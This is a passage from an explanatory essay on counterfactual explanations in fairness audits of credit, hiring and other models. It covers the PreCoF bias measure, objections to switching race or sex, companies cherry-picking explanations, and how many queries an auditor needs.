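The last assumption causes trouble with the features auditors care about most, because datasets usually record them as categories. Suppose the bank's formula also gave men 0.05 extra points, and our applicant is a woman who still scores −1.1. If sex could take any value between 0 and 1, the closest counterfactual would change it by 0.39 and reveal that the formula uses it. If sex can only be 0 or 1, the closest counterfactual that changes it is 2.98 away, so the search returns one that leaves sex unchanged and is 2.94 away. The auditor then wrongly concludes that the bank ignores sex. Switching sex directly for many applicants whose scores are close to 0 would be safer.

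The result is also specific to counterfactuals. Yadav and colleagues studied anchors, which describe a region where most inputs get the same decision, and found that in the worst case an auditor learns no more from anchors than from the decisions alone. For decision trees, they used a third kind of explanation, the path of questions that led to the decision. In a large tree trained on credit data, their auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that the model used sex, against 905 for random testing. This supports using explanations in audits, but it doesn't show that counterfactuals work as well on trees as on linear models.

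### Why an applicant's counterfactual can mislead an auditor

The counterfactual that suits our applicant best may be the wrong one for an auditor. The table lists four correct counterfactuals for the same refusal and what an auditor would conclude from each if they assumed that the model doesn't use any feature left unchanged.

| Counterfactual | Income | Debt | Years in job | Auditor's conclusion |
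|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest under L2 | +0.79 | −1.57 | +2.36 | The model uses all three features |
| Closest under L2 divided by MAD | +5.5 | −1.76 | +0.66 | The model uses all three features |
| Closest under L1 divided by MAD | +11 | no change | no change | The model uses only income (wrong) |
| Closest under L2, years in job fixed | +2.2 | −4.4 | no change | The model ignores years in job (wrong) |

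When the L2 distance is computed with each change divided by the feature's MAD, the changes no longer have the same ratio as the weights, but dividing each change by the square of that MAD restores the ratio. The sparse counterfactual lacks the information about debt and years.

A rule that keeps sex and race fixed also hides from an auditor whether changing them would change the prediction. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the features a person can change tend not to be the ones a decision-maker is forbidden to use. They conclude that one counterfactual can't both show a person what to change and show an auditor whether a forbidden feature affected the decision.

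Considering only the smallest change can also hide bias. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change. He would also have been hired if he were white. They argue that he should be able to use the second counterfactual to demand a review, even though it involves a larger change. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) similarly argues that a true counterfactual can still hide an unfair bias because it gives only part of the explanation.

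Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can also hide bias. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. If counterfactuals have to resemble real cases, no woman will learn that being taller would have got her the job. An auditor would want to know this, because height may be a proxy for sex.

Companies therefore need to produce different counterfactuals for applicants and auditors from the same model. Applicants need a few changes they can make, while auditors need a search that can change every feature and is run on many people, along with direct tests of features such as race and sex. Most existing methods serve applicants. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) observes that DiCE and FACE were built for recourse, not for fairness audits.

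### Using counterfactuals to look for discrimination

PreCoF is a method designed for auditors. It looks for two kinds of bias. Explicit bias is present when changing only the protected feature, such as sex, reverses a decision. To find implicit bias, Goethals and colleagues remove the protected feature from the data, retrain the model and test every remaining feature of every refused person, one at a time. They then calculate

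PreCoF of a feature = share of refused people in the protected group for whom changing this feature alone brings approval − the same share in the other group

The PreCoF paper gives an example with ten pupils and a model that predicts failure for anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ. The model predicts failure for four girls and three boys. Changing the school would reverse the prediction for all four girls but only one of the boys. The PreCoF of school is the difference between these shares, 4/4 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobbies predict the pupils' sex better than school does, but their PreCoF is 0 because the model doesn't use them. PreCoF can therefore pick out what the model uses, which correlation with sex alone can't do.

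Goethals and colleagues applied PreCoF to random forests trained on five public datasets. The last column of the table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups' rates of favourable predictions for three versions of the model: one with the protected feature, one without it, and one that also leaves out the feature with the highest PreCoF.

| Prediction | Decisions reversed by changing only the protected feature | Feature with highest PreCoF | Gap in the three models |
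|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 17.0, 17.1, 16.8 |
| Reoffending by young people in Catalonia | 7 foreigners, 0 locals | National group | 17.5, 11.9, 1.0 |
| Above-average school marks | 0 girls, 3 boys | School | 4.3, 11.5, 6.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 45 non-white, 3 white | Law school entrance score | 15.9, 14.3, 7.5 |
| Violent crime in a community | None | Share of children born to parents who never married | 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 |

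In the Catalan data, the method found an obvious fault. Removing only the "foreigner" column left the same information in the model, because national group also records foreign status. Removing both columns nearly closed the gap and lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.8%. The seven foreigners were a quarter of the 28 people the model predicted would reoffend. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 43%.

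The school data show why an auditor shouldn't stop at switching the protected feature. Switching sex revealed bias only against boys. But girls, who had higher marks on average, received fewer favourable predictions because more of them attended the school with the lower average. Removing sex from the data nearly tripled the gap in favourable predictions.

PreCoF changes one feature at a time, so it misses people who would need two changes to get a different decision. Its values also reflect both which features the model relies on and how close each group is to the decision boundary, without separating the two. In the bar exam data, the refused white candidates were closer to the boundary, so nearly every feature came up more often for them, whatever its role in the bias. An auditor should therefore report PreCoF alongside a measure of distance such as burden. A high value also does not prove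 discrimination. Goethals and colleagues leave it to courts and policymakers to decide whether using a feature such as the entrance score is justified.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a test that uses fewer resources to audit software that ranks job applicants. The software scores each application twice, once as submitted and once after neutralising features that may reveal a protected characteristic, so an audit of 10,000 decisions takes 20,000 queries. The test flags every decision that changes for the auditor to investigate. Each flag is supported by an actual change in the outcome, but the test misses any revealing feature that nobody listed.

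A complete audit needs more tests because it must cover combinations of protected features. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that would reject an applicant if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Testing race and sex separately would miss this. Two yes-or-no features give three combinations to test, five give 31 and ten give 1,023.

### The objection to switching race or sex

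In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argue that tests like these may not make sense. Their example is the statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To evaluate it, we have to imagine someone who isn't Latina but is otherwise identical to Nora. That treats being Latina as a separate part of her that could change while her education, neighbourhood and income stay the same.

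Whether this is possible depends on what race is. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe three views:

- **Race is a biological property** that people inherit. This view fits the test best, but Kasirzadeh and Smart consider it scientifically outdated and say that it has served to justify oppression.
- **Races do not exist.** On this view, there is nothing to switch.
- **Race is a product of history and power.** On this view, being Latina partly consists in how society has treated a person, so it makes little sense to change Nora's race and leave the rest of her life as it was.

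They don't reject all uses of counterfactuals. They ask researchers to say which view of race they take, what they hold fixed and why, and what the analysis leaves out by turning race into a variable.

One response is to let other features change along with race. Kusner and colleagues do this with a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about a person. They define a prediction as counterfactually fair if, under that model, it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Goethals and colleagues object that such a model rests on assumptions nobody can test, and Kasirzadeh and Smart think such a model still treats race as something that can be switched. FlipTest, by Black and colleagues, avoids causal models. It matches each woman with a similar man in the data and compares the audited model's decisions on the two, though someone still has to choose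 what counts as similar.

The objection is strong against claims about Nora's life but weaker against claims about a program. If a university's software rejects her record and accepts the same record with a different entry under "race", the software uses that entry. An auditor can establish this without any theory of race, and Huang and Grote think this finding can be enough to justify demanding a review.

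The objection matters most when the test finds no difference. The bank's formula doesn't include sex, so switching sex in its records would never change a decision. But if our applicant has only one year in the job because of childcare, the switch leaves that one year in place, as though a man in her position would have had the same career break. An auditor who concluded that the bank treats women and men equally would have overlooked the most likely cause of unequal treatment. Switching a protected feature can therefore show that a model discriminates directly but not that it is fair.

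### When the company chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as when a team looks for faults in its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has an interest in giving one that is hard to challenge.

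They argue that this conflict defeats the purpose of the explanation, because a company has so many counterfactuals to choose from. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different ones for each person. Counterfactuals also depend on the model. Of those generated for a typical person under boosted decision trees, fewer than half also worked under a logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none. No test can identify the one true explanation, because a complicated model has no single reason for its decision. Companies can use this freedom to choose misleading explanations, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

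This argument applies when someone asks a company for "the reason" for a decision and has to accept whatever answer the company gives. It is weaker when an auditor asks a precise question. "Would this decision change if only the applicant's sex changed?" has one right answer for a given model, even if many other counterfactuals exist.

Bordt and colleagues make a second argument, which also applies to precise questions. An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether explanations match it. But an examiner who can query the model could measure unequal treatment directly, and so doesn't need the company's explanations.

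The result by Yadav and colleagues seems to contradict this, since one counterfactual saves hundreds of queries, but the saving depends on trusting the company. An auditor who doesn't trust it has to check that the counterfactual is valid, which takes one query, and that it is the closest. For the second check, Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling inputs nearer to the original. If any of them gets the other decision, the company's counterfactual wasn't the closest.

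The number of queries this check takes depends on the size of the error and the number of features. Suppose the bank's software mistakenly reported 11 thousand more in income as our applicant's closest counterfactual under L2. About 30% of all points within that distance would lead to approval, so a few queries would expose the mistake. If the reported counterfactual were just 5% further away than the true closest, only about one point in 600 would lead to approval. The check takes many more queries when there are more features. For a linear model with 100 features, if the reported counterfactual were twice as far away as the closest one, fewer than one in ten million points within that distance would expose the error.

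Yadav and colleagues accept this, and say that an auditor who catches a company lying can go back to random testing, which needs no explanations. Their proof is therefore compatible with the argument by Bordt and colleagues, since a counterfactual from the company saves work only if the auditor has some other reason to believe it.

### What applicants could check together

Refused applicants could also pool their letters and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied how much information such a group would need. In their set-up, each explanation has a region around a person's case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. The group sees a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and can't choose inputs to test. It tries to estimate how often the explanations fail. An explanation fails if its rule disagrees with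 the model on more than a chosen share of the cases in its region.

The number of cases an auditor needs depends on the smallest region an explanation covers, because checking an explanation requires seeing other people who fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the minimum number of cases grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the share of the population in that region. If an explanation covers one applicant in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million cases. They also proved that an auditor can succeed with about this minimum number, so explanations that cover large regions can be checked.

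With many features, the regions can become tiny. In one constructed example, the data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and points on the middle sphere get a different decision from the rest. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Real data may be easier, but even a simple pattern can produce explanations that no group of customers could check.

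Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg cover anchors and methods based on gradients, such as LIME. They don't discuss counterfactuals, but part of their argument still applies. Calling a counterfactual the closest means that nobody nearer to the original gets the other decision, and applicants can check this only if some of them are that near. The impossibility result is therefore a good reason not to rely on pooled letters, but it doesn't apply to an auditor who can choose which inputs to test.

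### Auditors who run their own search

The obvious solution is for auditors to calculate the counterfactuals themselves. In *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models*, Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) reply to Bordt and colleagues that independent auditors should run methods like PreCoF and courts should judge the patterns the auditors find. Bordt and colleagues allow for this, saying that an examiner's own tests may resemble an explanation method and that what matters is who designs and runs the tests.

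Fixing the method in advance also helps, because the company can't choose it after seeing the results. PreCoF goes further by testing every feature instead of stopping at the first counterfactual it finds. When Goethals and colleagues used NICE instead, they found broadly the same patterns but missed some cases of explicit bias. But a complete search is practical only when few features change at once. With 20 features and ten values to try for each, testing single features takes 200 queries per person, and testing pairs takes 19,000 more.

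Some doubt remains if the company itself runs the agreed method. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that even an auditor with full access to the stated procedure can check only that the explanations are consistent with it. The auditor can't confirm that the company considered no alternatives.

Huang and Grote propose giving some of this power to the people affected. A refused applicant could try a limited number of changes on the model. One person could test whether race mattered, while another could test a personality score that reflects a mental illness. Neither a company nor an auditor can predict every test people will need. But a few queries per person can't show a pattern across groups, and Huang and Grote stress that one unfair decision doesn't prove that a model discriminates against a whole group.

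How much work an audit takes depends on what the auditor can see. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) measured how many cases an auditor needed in order to test whether two groups received favourable decisions at different rates. For one model, the average was 2,349 cases when the auditor saw only the decisions and 708 when the auditor saw the model's raw scores. On an easier dataset, the figures were 191 and 77. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies the trade-off between how much of the model's interior an auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make and how large a network the auditor trains to analyse the answers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call for auditors to have more access, perhaps including the model's parameters or training data, but leave open which kinds of access would be enough.

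An auditor with unlimited queries to a hiring model can search for a counterfactual for every applicant the company rejected and still learn nothing about the people who never applied. In *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, Hansen and Loftus (2023) simulated 2,000 job seekers, in which 63% of one gender applied for a job but only 23% of the other did. They tested a different tool, which plots a model's average prediction as one feature changes, but the difficulty applies to counterfactuals too.
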